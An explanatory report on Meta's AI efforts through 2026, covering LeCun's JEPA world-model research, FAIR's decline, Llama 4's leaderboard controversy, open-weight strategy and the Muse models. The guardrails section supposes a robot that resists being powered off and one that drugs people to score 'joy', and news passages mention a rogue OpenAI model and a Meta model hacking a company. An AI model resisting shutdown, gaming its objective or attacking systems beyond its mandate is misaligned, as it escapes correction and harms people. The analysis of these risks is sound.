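A 3D artist sued Meta, accusing it of stripping copyright information from art used in AI training. A judge dismissed the suit in August 2026 but let the artist try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

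### Strike 3 Holdings

Strike 3 Holdings and Counterlife Media, which produce adult films, sued Meta in 2025, alleging that it downloaded 2,973 of their films through BitTorrent to train AI. At $150,000 per film, they could win as much as $446 million, according to Van der Sar in *Adult Film Producer Unmasks Prolific 'John Doe' Torrent Pirate as Meta Executive*.

In June 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the suit, finding that the allegations supported an inference of a "coordinated effort" to gather data, according to Law360's *Meta Must Face Porn Studio's IP Suit Over AI Training*. A judge assumes the alleged facts are true at that stage, so the ruling is not evidence that they are.

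Meta denies using the films for AI. Van der Sar reports in *Meta Employees 'Interacted' With Pirated Copies of Adult Films, Filing Shows* that the company's own investigation found employees who appeared to have viewed or opened them. Meta says it found no evidence that these employees used torrents, that it authorized none of the activity, and that most of the internet addresses in the suit belong to third parties. Strike 3 also points to nearly 20,000 files downloaded through the home connection of a person it identifies as a Reality Labs executive. Meta replies that the person had left the company before the alleged downloads, which Strike 3 disputes. The public evidence so far is at least as consistent with personal viewing as with training, and the parties were still gathering evidence in late October 2026.

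### What is known about the Muse data

Much less is public about the data behind the Muse models, apart from Muse Glimmer's use of Muse Spark's outputs. The most specific claim comes from the October lawsuits, which allege that from about mid-2025 Meta bought printed books in bulk, scanned them and trained Muse on the text, in an operation the complaints call Project Vellum. According to PayAuthors' *231 authors file four parallel suits against Meta over Llama and Muse* (2026), the complaints attribute this to Meta's written answers in related cases. That makes the claim more credible than a bare accusation, though no court has ruled on it.

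It is unclear how many books Meta scanned, or whether Muse was also trained on shadow libraries, private licenses, assistant chats or employee recordings. If the allegation is true, Meta is in a safer legal position than before, because Alsup held in Anthropic's case that a company may scan books it has bought. But buying a copy of each book does not address Chhabria's concern about dilution, because people can use a model trained on purchased books to flood the market as easily as one trained on pirated books.

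## World-model research and the decline of FAIR, 2022–2026

Yann LeCun thought the industry, including most of Meta from 2023, was building the wrong kind of AI. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposed a different design. FAIR worked on parts of it for the next three years while language models took over the rest of Meta's AI work.

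LeCun started by observing that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems need millions of examples and still drive worse. He thinks the teenager learns faster because they have been building a world model since infancy. A new driver already knows, without having to crash, that taking a bend too fast will end in a skid.

### How the system would choose an action

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules. A single decision would go roughly like this:

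1. The configurator sets up the other modules for the task.
2. The perception module turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state of the world.
3. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
4. The world model predicts the states those actions would lead to.
5. The cost module gives the predicted states a single score, where higher is worse. Part of this score, the intrinsic cost, is fixed, and training cannot change it. A trained part, the critic, estimates the intrinsic cost further into the future.
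6. The actor changes the sequence to lower the score, and steps 4 to 6 repeat until it finds a good plan. The system then carries out the first action, looks at the result and plans again.

The sixth module, a short-term memory, stores states and their costs so that the critic can learn from them.

Since the 1950s, engineers have controlled machines by using a predictive model to plan. LeCun would also have the machine learn the model, mostly by watching, and plan at several levels. In a plan for getting from an office in New York to Paris, the top level is to go to the airport and catch a plane, the next is to take a taxi to the airport, and a lower level contains the steps for reaching the street.

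LeCun later named this approach objective-driven AI. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, divided the cost into a task objective and guardrails. If $s_t$ is the predicted state after action $a_t$, the system looks for the actions that achieve

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \; C(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} G(s_t)$$

Here $C$ measures how far the final state is from the goal, and $G$ is the guardrail cost, which engineers fix in advance. Because $G$ applies to every state along the way, a plan that reaches the goal is still penalized if it passes through harmful states.

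This is what LeCun means by safety "by design, not by fine-tuning". A language model learns from examples to refuse dangerous requests, and an unusual prompt can get around that training. An objective-driven system would check each plan against the guardrails before acting, whatever the prompt. Engineers could also see from the plan which predicted result led the system to choose it.

### Predicting without pixels

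Learning the world model is the hard part. The next second of a video, unlike the next token of a text, has too many possibilities to list, and a model trained to predict each pixel wastes capacity on details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

LeCun's answer is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Let $x$ be a stretch of video and $y$ the stretch that follows. An encoder $E$ turns each into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a predictor $P$ tries to work out the second list from the first. Training minimizes the distance between the prediction and the real thing:

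$$D\big(P(E(x), z),\; E(y)\big)$$

The variable $z$ represents what $x$ does not determine, such as whether the car ahead will turn left or right. Changing $z$ gives different plausible futures. The encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, like the leaves.

This freedom also means that training can fail in a way researchers call collapse. If the encoder produces the same list of numbers for every video, the predictor can always output that list. The distance is then zero, even though the model has learned nothing. A model that predicts pixels can't collapse this way, because it can't change the pixels it must match.

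One remedy is to also train on mismatched pairs of clips and push their representations apart, but this becomes impractical when representations are long. LeCun prefers to constrain the representations directly. His VICReg method requires each number in the list to vary from clip to clip, which rules out a constant list, and discourages different numbers from carrying the same information.

FAIR's video models use another remedy, a second encoder that produces the target and whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to match the target but never adjusts the target to make the match easier. LeCun wrote of this family of methods in his slides that "we don't completely understand why it works". In November 2025 he and Randall Balestriero published LeJEPA, which drops the second encoder and pushes the representations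 toward a bell-shaped distribution that spreads equally in every direction.

### V-JEPA 2

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, June 2025) was the fullest test of the idea at Meta. It trained an encoder with a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video, mostly from YouTube, by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the representations of the missing parts.

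The resulting model was good at recognizing motion and predicting what people would do next. On a test with videos of people cooking, it had to name the action that would begin one second later. It scored 39.7 on a measure that gives credit if the right answer is among five predictions, while the previous best system, with eight times as many weights, scored 27.6. Accuracy fell when the model had to predict further ahead.

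The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The video came with a record of the arm's movements but no labels for the tasks or for success. The researchers gave a robot a picture of the desired result. The software tried 800 actions in the world model and refined the best of them over ten rounds. The arm then made the most promising move, and the software planned again from a new camera image. Each action took 16 seconds to plan. With a rival world model that generated video, planning took four minutes per action, and the robot never picked up an object and put it in the right place.

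The table compares V-JEPA 2 with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded robot movements. The robot arms were in two labs that appeared in neither model's robot training data. Each figure is the average of ten trials in each lab.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
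| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

With only 20 trials per task, the exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers also helped the robots in the pick-and-place tasks by supplying pictures of the intermediate steps, which the system would work out for itself in LeCun's full design. They also tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one that worked. Still, the robots were working with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms, and the model's training included less than three days of robot video.

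Later work has tried to fix these weaknesses. In March 2026 FAIR's V-JEPA 2.1 raised the success rate for grasping by 20 percentage points. A planner called GRASP, which the Quebec AI institute Mila lists among LeCun's work, handles longer tasks by working on all the intermediate states at once. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that May 2026 preprints from LeCun's circle supported the JEPA objective mathematically but found current models brittle. No published JEPA system comes close to LeCun's own standard, a cat's ability to get around the physical world.

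### What the guardrails would have to contain

Even if the research succeeds completely, the safety of such a system depends on the function $G$, and writing that function may be as hard as aligning a language model.

The formula adds the guardrail cost to the task cost, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a guardrail, as with Stuart Russell's coffee robot. Engineers could avoid this by forbidding some states absolutely, but they would still have to anticipate every unacceptable state.

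LeCun's examples show how easily a robot's objectives can go wrong. In the 2022 paper he suggests that a robot could "feel good" when its battery is full, when its actions affect the world, or when it perceives joy in people nearby. A capable robot designed to keep its battery full has a reason to stop people from cutting off its power. One scored on visible joy could get a high score by drugging the people around it. LeCun meant these only as illustrations, and engineers could replace them, but a planner searches for actions that minimize its cost function, so it will tend to find the flaws in any replacement.

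The world model adds two more ways to fail. A plan can pass every guardrail because the model mispredicted its results. A JEPA encoder also discards some information by design, so a guardrail that relies on the representation can't penalize a harm the encoder left out. Making the guardrails impossible to change protects them from bad training but also prevents their errors from being corrected.

I think we can fairly claim only that the design puts the rules in one place, where engineers can read and test them.

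That would be an improvement on tuning, but nobody has tried it on anything dangerous. The 2022 paper describes its cost functions only in words, and the V-JEPA 2 robots minimized the distance to a goal image with no guardrail cost function.

### Do errors compound?

LeCun's best-known technical argument against language models fits on one slide of the Harvard lecture. Let $e$ be the chance that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

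$$(1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is about one in 23,000. LeCun concluded that these models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, where the model makes a real choice, and that grammar and context nearly determine the rest. If only 20 of the 1,000 tokens carry a 1% risk of error and the others carry none, the chance of a correct answer is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%.

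The formula also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, though language models often go back and fix a bad step. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which defends a pessimistic view, explicitly assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. Assran and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2's prediction errors also accumulate, and that the robot compensates by taking a new camera image after every move. A language model does much the same when it runs its code and reads the error message.

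Finally, the formula describes a single attempt that nobody checks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a 20-disk puzzle, more than a million steps, without a mistake. It asked a language model for each step several times and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. Suppose each vote is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, and there is only one wrong answer to choose. The wrong answer then wins with probability

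$$\frac{0.01^3}{0.99^3 + 0.01^3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

and a run of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.9% of the time. Voting helps much less when the model tends to repeat the same mistake, and it works best on a task that divides into small, clear steps. It does show that a 1% error rate need not doom a long task.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that even when errors do snowball, the model may have learned a good plan and only failed to carry it out. The formula therefore can't support LeCun's broader claim that language models don't plan.

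### The forecast and the Riemann hypothesis

The same slides list "reasoning, planning, math" among the things language models are not good for. Another slide shows a prompt asking Meta's image generator for a Harvard mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an intelligent robot. Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with the help of Claude less than three years later.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it and confirmed that every step was valid (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). If each line independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all 17 million were right would be about 4 in 100 million. Alpöge has admitted that most of the length is probably unnecessary (Landymore,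 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), but every line still had to pass the checkers.

LeCun could reply that a language model working with a checker may count as part of the redesign he asked for, since Lean works rather like one of his fixed cost functions and rejects every invalid step, however persuasive it looks. He could also point to the human guidance. Marcus (2026) stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months. That limits what the proof shows about AI working alone, but it does not make the formula right, because nobody corrects 17 million lines by hand.

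His forecast about mathematics was wrong if it included systems built around language models. His claim about the physical world is more plausible, because a robot in a kitchen has no equivalent of Lean for checking whether its next move is valid. LeCun also argues that text contains too little information. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much data as a large language model's training text. But neighboring frames of video are nearly identical, and JEPA itself starts by discarding most of the visual data, so the comparison exaggerates how much the child learns from those bytes.

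In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that "just scaling up" language models will never produce human-level AI. This claim is hard to test because developers now do more than scale models up; they also train them to reason, give them tools and check their work. In July 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that LeCun still considered language models a dead end.

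### How FAIR lost the language models

Meta's leaders backed large language models instead. On February 27, 2023, three days after FAIR announced LLaMA, Zuckerberg created the GenAI organization under Chris Cox, the chief product officer. GenAI, rather than FAIR, would build LLaMA's successors.

The Information reported in 2023 that the LLaMA team, largely in Paris, had competed for chips with the team behind OPT, and that the dispute contributed to departures. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left that spring to co-found Mistral AI, a French company that soon released its own open-weight models. Business Insider found in May 2025 that 11 of the LLaMA paper's 14 authors had left Meta.

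In January 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR under Cox as well, to bring it closer to GenAI. This narrowed the gap between research and products that had troubled Meta for years, but it also put the lab in more direct competition with a group that had deadlines and Zuckerberg's attention. Former employees told Fortune in April 2025 that FAIR was "dying a slow death". LeCun called it a new beginning, in which the lab could return to long-term research now that GenAI handled language models.

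Joelle Pineau, who had led FAIR since 2023, announced her departure that same month and later joined the AI company Cohere. Her successor was Robert Fergus, who had helped start the lab with LeCun and since spent about five years at Google DeepMind.

### The 2025 cuts and LeCun's exit

When Zuckerberg formed Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025, FAIR became one of its units, and LeCun began reporting to Alexandr Wang. FAIR's researchers had largely chosen their own problems, but in August Wang told staff that FAIR's ideas should feed into the large models that a separate group, TBD Lab, was training.

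Meta also tightened its publishing rules. The Information reported in October 2025 that FAIR's papers now needed an additional internal review, and that LeCun had talked to colleagues about resigning. FAIR continued to publish, but the change threatened the openness that had helped the lab hire.

On October 22, 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from the superintelligence organization. The cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams, but not TBD Lab. Wang wrote that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Yuandong Tian, a research director at FAIR, lost his job.

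LeCun confirmed four weeks later that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company. He is executive chairman of the company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), which is named after his term for the research program. It has raised $1.03 billion to build world models, according to Tech Times. Michael Rabbat, a senior researcher on V-JEPA 2, joined him.

FAIR produced LLaMA, and V-JEPA 2 appeared in the same month that Meta hired Wang, so failure alone does not explain the lab's decline. But a robot that needs 16 seconds to plan each move was no use to a company trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and progress in language models since then has largely supported Meta's choice of technology. In making that choice, however, Meta lost its leading advocate of a design with explicit guardrails.

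### FAIR in December 2026

FAIR is now a research unit within Meta Superintelligence Labs. It still works on long-term problems and publishes some of its results, but it no longer sets the direction of Meta's AI. Fergus appears to still be in charge. *Meta's new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone* (Chow, 2026) uses "AI research chief" for Dawn Song, a computer security expert who joined in June 2026, but Song is a vice president of AI research, a different post from head of FAIR.

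## Meta's case for open weights, Llama 4 and the rise of Chinese models, 2024–2026

On July 23, 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg published an open letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", explaining why a company would spend billions on AI models and then give them away. He thought AI would develop as operating systems had, with free Linux displacing the closed versions of Unix, and he expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. Chinese companies took the lead in open-weight models that year instead. In April 2026, as The Decoder noted, Meta released its first frontier model without open weights.

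### The reasons in Zuckerberg's letter

Meta reaches most of its users through phones, and Zuckerberg complained that Apple's fees and rules had kept it from building products it wanted. He did not want another company to have similar control over Meta's AI. Meta could avoid that by training its own model, even without publishing the weights. He argued that publishing them was still necessary because Llama could keep up with closed rivals only if many outsiders built tools and chips for it.

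Zuckerberg told developers that they could run the largest Llama 3.1 model on their own machines for about half the price of using GPT-4o. He had also been telling investors since 2023 that shared AI tools would bring Meta savings similar to those from the Open Compute Project. Meta had published its server designs through that project, and suppliers standardized on them, which saved the company billions of dollars.

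The comparison with Linux is weak when it comes to outside improvements. A programmer who fixes a bug in Linux can send the maintainers a few lines of code to merge. Someone who trains Llama further ends up with a different set of billions of numbers, and Meta has no good way to merge those into its next model, which starts training from random values. Meta mostly gets back ideas and supporting software, such as Georgi Gerganov's program for running LLaMA on a laptop. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained two Llama models on the outputs of its own reasoning model and published the results, which both Meta and its competitors could learn from.

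**Safety.** Zuckerberg argued that open models should be safer because many people can examine them, and that large institutions running the same models could keep smaller bad actors in check. But nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code, so outsiders mostly learn about a model by testing it. Testing does reveal faults, but Meta can't fix them in the copies people already have, and modest further training removes a model's refusals. People get around the safeguards on closed models too, but the developer can cut off an abuser and correct the model for everyone at once.

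A later incident supported Zuckerberg's case for open weights. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, said it had used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI model, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Closed models restricted cybersecurity work. However, an attacker could have used the Chinese model just as freely.

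Zuckerberg wrote that publishing Llama would not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta did not sell access to models. This was his best commercial argument, though court filings later showed that Meta takes a share of revenue from companies that host Llama. The argument is weaker now that Meta offers its Muse models to outside developers through its own service.

Some people doubted that these were the real reasons and argued that Meta had embraced openness because it came late to AI, according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024). A leader would give away its advantage by publishing its model, but a company that is behind gives up little and may draw customers away from the leaders. If the doubters were right, Meta would become less open as it caught up.

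### How many people used Llama

Meta reported 650 million downloads of Llama and models derived from it by December 2024, and 1.2 billion by April 2025. It counted more than 85,000 derived models on Hugging Face. AT&T used Llama in customer service, Spotify used it to explain recommendations, and DoorDash's engineers used it to search internal documents and review code.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people used Llama. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, so a server that fetches the model every time it restarts can add hundreds of downloads, while a company that downloads it once and serves millions of customers adds only one. Many "derived models" are only compressed copies. Download totals also depend on which downloads are included. In October 2025 Llama had about 346 million downloads on Hugging Face, less than a third of the figure Meta had announced six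 months earlier.

Surveys of businesses showed more modest use of open models. In mid-2025 the venture firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that open models handled 13% of companies' AI workloads, down from 19% six months earlier.

### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, and announced a third that was still in training.

| Model | Total weights (billions) | Weights used per token (billions) | Experts | Weights published |
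|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 109 | 17 | 16 | Yes |
| Maverick | 400 | 17 | 128 | Yes |
| Behemoth | nearly 2,000 | 288 | 16 | No |

Earlier Llamas used every weight for every token. Llama 4 was Meta's first mixture-of-experts model, a design that divides some layers into many smaller networks called experts. When a token, represented by a list of numbers $x$, reaches such a layer, a small router gives each expert $j$ a score $r_j(x)$. The token then passes through one expert that all tokens share and through the expert with the highest score. Leaving out a scaling factor, the layer computes

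$$y = E_{\text{shared}}(x) + E_i(x), \qquad i = \arg\max_j r_j(x)$$

Training adjusts the router along with the experts, so nobody assigns subjects to the experts. Maverick needs only about one twenty-fourth as much arithmetic per token as Llama 3.1 405B. It saves far less memory, because the computer has to keep every expert loaded in case the next token needs it.

That suited companies with large servers, but many people had chosen Llama because they could run the small versions at home. Even a compressed Scout was meant for a data-center chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

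Meta used Behemoth to help train the other two models and said it beat leading closed models on several science and mathematics tests. Meta never released Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that the company had delayed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough.

### The special version of Maverick

Meta advertised Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That put it in second place. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If model A is rated $d$ points above model B, its expected share of the votes is

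$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

Maverick's LMArena score came from an "experimental chat version" that people could not download. Meta had disclosed its use of this version, but not prominently. The experimental version gave long, chatty answers full of emoji, which voters liked. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the customization clearer. When LMArena tested the released version of Maverick, the model ranked 32nd.

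"The Leaderboard Illusion", a study released later that month, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. LMArena disputed parts of the study, but testing many variants and publishing the best score inflates a rating even without any tuning. If all 27 were equally good and each rating had a random error of about 10 points, the highest would be expected to land about 20 points above its true level.

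Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the GenAI organization, denied a separate rumor that Meta had trained the models on test questions. Within weeks, Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel that tuning a version of Maverick to reach the top of the ranking was relatively easy, and that the released model had no such tuning. In January 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun didn't run the Llama 4 team and wasn't neutral, since he had disagreed with Meta's direction, but his claim about different models matches what LMArena found.

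### How Chinese models overtook Llama

Alibaba's Qwen family passed Llama in total Hugging Face downloads in the autumn of 2025, reaching about 385 million by October. Researchers at Stanford reported that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of the site's downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American ones. In September, 63% of newly published derived models were built on Chinese models. These counts have the same flaws as Meta's, but the derived models show what developers were choosing for new work.

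By August 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash. Reuters said their performance rivaled that of top American systems. In October, Lambert (2026) estimated in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without two American releases that week, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

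Several of Meta's choices helped Chinese developers. DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in January 2025, but Meta released Llama 4 in April without a reasoning model. Three weeks later, Alibaba released Qwen 3 under a standard license with none of Llama's special conditions. It came in eight sizes, the smallest of which could run on a phone. Meta then released no new open language model for 16 months.

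American labs often give another explanation, that Chinese companies distilled American models. Distillation may well have sped up their progress, but it can't explain why Meta fell behind, because Meta had more chips than any of these companies and its own two-trillion-parameter model to distill from.

### Muse Spark stays closed

Zuckerberg had begun to retreat from the 2024 letter before the Muse models existed. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, read this as possible preparation for scaling back. On that week's investor call, Zuckerberg wondered whether publishing very large models mainly helped competitors, a worry he had dismissed a year earlier.

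The table shows what Meta then did with its language models.

| Model | Released | Decision on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | Withheld |
| Muse Glimmer | August 10 | Published the same day |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | Promised on August 10, published on October 15 as Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2 | Undecided at release |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | October | Withheld |

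When Muse Spark came out, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The first, Muse Glimmer, followed four months later.

Glimmer's 30 billion weights would normally take up about 55 gigabytes of memory. Meta stored each weight in four bits, which cut that to under 20 gigabytes, so the model runs on a computer with one consumer graphics card. It was not meant to compete with Kimi K3. In Meta's own tests, Glimmer beat Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma4-31B on half of about two dozen benchmarks that Meta chose, including tests of online research and code generation, SiliconANGLE reported.

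### The August 2026 essay

Zuckerberg published "The Future is for Everyone" on the same day as Glimmer and days after a Meta model had hacked another company, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). He wrote that people who consider AI too dangerous for ordinary people usually propose an extreme concentration of power as the remedy, which he called "inherently problematic" (Griffin and Wagner, 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*). He also argued that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, and that institutions will gain power over individuals if those labs lead.

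PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising". Meta is one of the institutions whose power is in question. It keeps control of a personal agent that runs on its servers, but publishing a model's weights gives control to whoever downloads them. Publishing weights is therefore the part of Meta's program that best fits the essay, and Meta does this for all its models except the best one.

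Zuckerberg had several requests for the US government:

- remove regulatory obstacles to developing open models
- speed up the construction of power plants and other infrastructure
- protect distillation
- take early access to the most powerful models and use skilled engineers to find and patch security flaws.

He did not want early access to delay public releases, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg's Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*. That could work for ordinary software flaws, which engineers can patch before criminals find them, but not for a danger that has no quick patch, such as help with biological weapons. With open weights, the government can prevent such harm only before publication, so early access is of little use there unless it can lead to a delay.

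The request on distillation set Meta against its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), and the Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that do it. Zuckerberg defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). His case was reasonable, since American developers also use distillation and a broad ban would hurt them. But a distilled model can inherit much of the original's ability without its safeguards. Meta also has its own interest in the principle, because it is defending itself in court for training on other people's books.

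Meta doesn't fully apply the principle to its own models. The restrictions in the Muse Spark Open license also cover the model's outputs, and Lambert thinks the license leaves it unclear whether developers can safely train other models on those outputs.

### Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder

On August 10 Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that on September 2 Meta still planned to publish them but hadn't decided about the newer Muse Spark 1.3. Meta released the weights on October 15 as Muse Spark Open. Some observers suspected that the model was really version 1.3, damaged by safety training. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta engineers, confirms that it is version 1.2. Lambert estimated that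 the extra safety training lowered the model's score by one point on a widely used index of model ability.

Muse Spark Open is another mixture-of-experts model, with 816 billion weights, and it uses 42 billion of them per token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per weight, the model just fits. Apple's memory delivers 1.2 trillion bytes per second, so reading the 42 billion weights for one token takes about 0.035 seconds. Reading all 816 billion would take 0.68 seconds, which is too slow for most work.

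The extra safety training was meant to make the model harder to misuse when it runs without Meta's other safeguards. But anyone can train the model further, and Meta released software for doing so on the same day. Meta said the model had met the thresholds in its risk framework. The full evaluation report was to be "available soon", so outsiders could download the weights before they could read the detailed evidence for releasing them.

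Lambert ranked Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and close to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which had been out for two and three months respectively. Meta had narrowed the gap by about half. He expected many people to adopt the model anyway, because Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and ability.

Days earlier, Meta had launched Muse Wonder, which Lambert placed among the leading closed models, without releasing its weights. According to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Wang said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Wang expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomed that.

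Meta became less open as it caught up, as the doubters of 2024 would have predicted. Safety concerns could also explain this, since the strongest models are the most dangerous to publish. Meta withheld Muse Spark in April and published an improved version six months later. By then Chinese companies had published stronger models, so the release added less danger, and Meta had a better model of its own, so it also gave away less. I doubt that Meta's public statements are enough to distinguish a safety motive from a competitive one.

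### The House report on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on China, published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, whose chief executive Tony Xu sits on Meta's board, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

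The chairmen attributed this to the models' low cost, easy customization and near-frontier performance, and found that the United States had no competitive alternative at the price buyers wanted (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compared the models to Huawei network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the chairmen expect the same of Chinese models.

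The comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash estimated that replacing a model could take six months, but that estimate was for one model embedded in a larger system. The committees also acknowledged that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Their warning about hidden behavior is more serious. They found that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, even though anyone can download and examine the weights. If that is right, it also weakens Zuckerberg's argument that open models are safer because people can inspect them.

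The chairmen agreed with Zuckerberg that the country needs strong American open models. But they wanted to punish the "illicit extraction" of American models' capabilities, while he wanted to protect distillation.

Muse Spark Open had been available for five weeks by then. Its license may keep it from replacing the Chinese models at companies like these, because a business with more than $20 million in monthly revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta to build the model into its products. Airbnb and DoorDash both earn many times that, and they have not paid the developers of the Chinese models they use.

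## The superintelligence lab and the Muse models, 2025–2026

After Llama 4's poor reception in April 2025, Zuckerberg decided to rebuild the team behind Meta's language models. He messaged Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old chief executive of the data company Scale AI, to ask for a call. They talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. According to Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, the memo's two main principles were to hire a small number of exceptionally able people and to be willing to start from scratch.

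Zuckerberg and Wang told this story in October 2026 to John Collison, a podcast host whose brother Patrick sits on Meta's board. They had just released the lab's best model, which may have made their account of the early plans more flattering, but Meta did largely follow the memo.

### The Scale AI deal

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, valuing the company at about $29 billion. Alexandr Wang, Scale's chief executive, left to run Meta's AI work and took a few colleagues with him. Scale supplied labeled training data to most of the leading labs, so Wang knew what data they were buying and who worked there, but he had never led the training of a frontier model.

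The stake carried no voting rights, so Meta avoided the automatic antitrust review that a takeover would have triggered. The deal also hurt Scale's business. OpenAI and Google soon cut back their work with Scale because neither wanted a company half-owned by Meta to see its training data, and in July Scale laid off 14% of its staff. The price makes more sense as the cost of hiring Wang than as an investment in data labeling.

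### Four groups

Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo to employees on June 30, 2025. Wang became chief AI officer, and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, took charge of products and applied research. The memo named eleven recruits, most of them from OpenAI. One of them, ChatGPT co-creator Shengjia Zhao, became the lab's chief scientist in July.

In August Wang divided the organization into four groups:

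- TBD Lab, a small team under Wang that trains the large models
- FAIR, for long-term research
- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman
- MSL Infra, which builds the computing systems the others use

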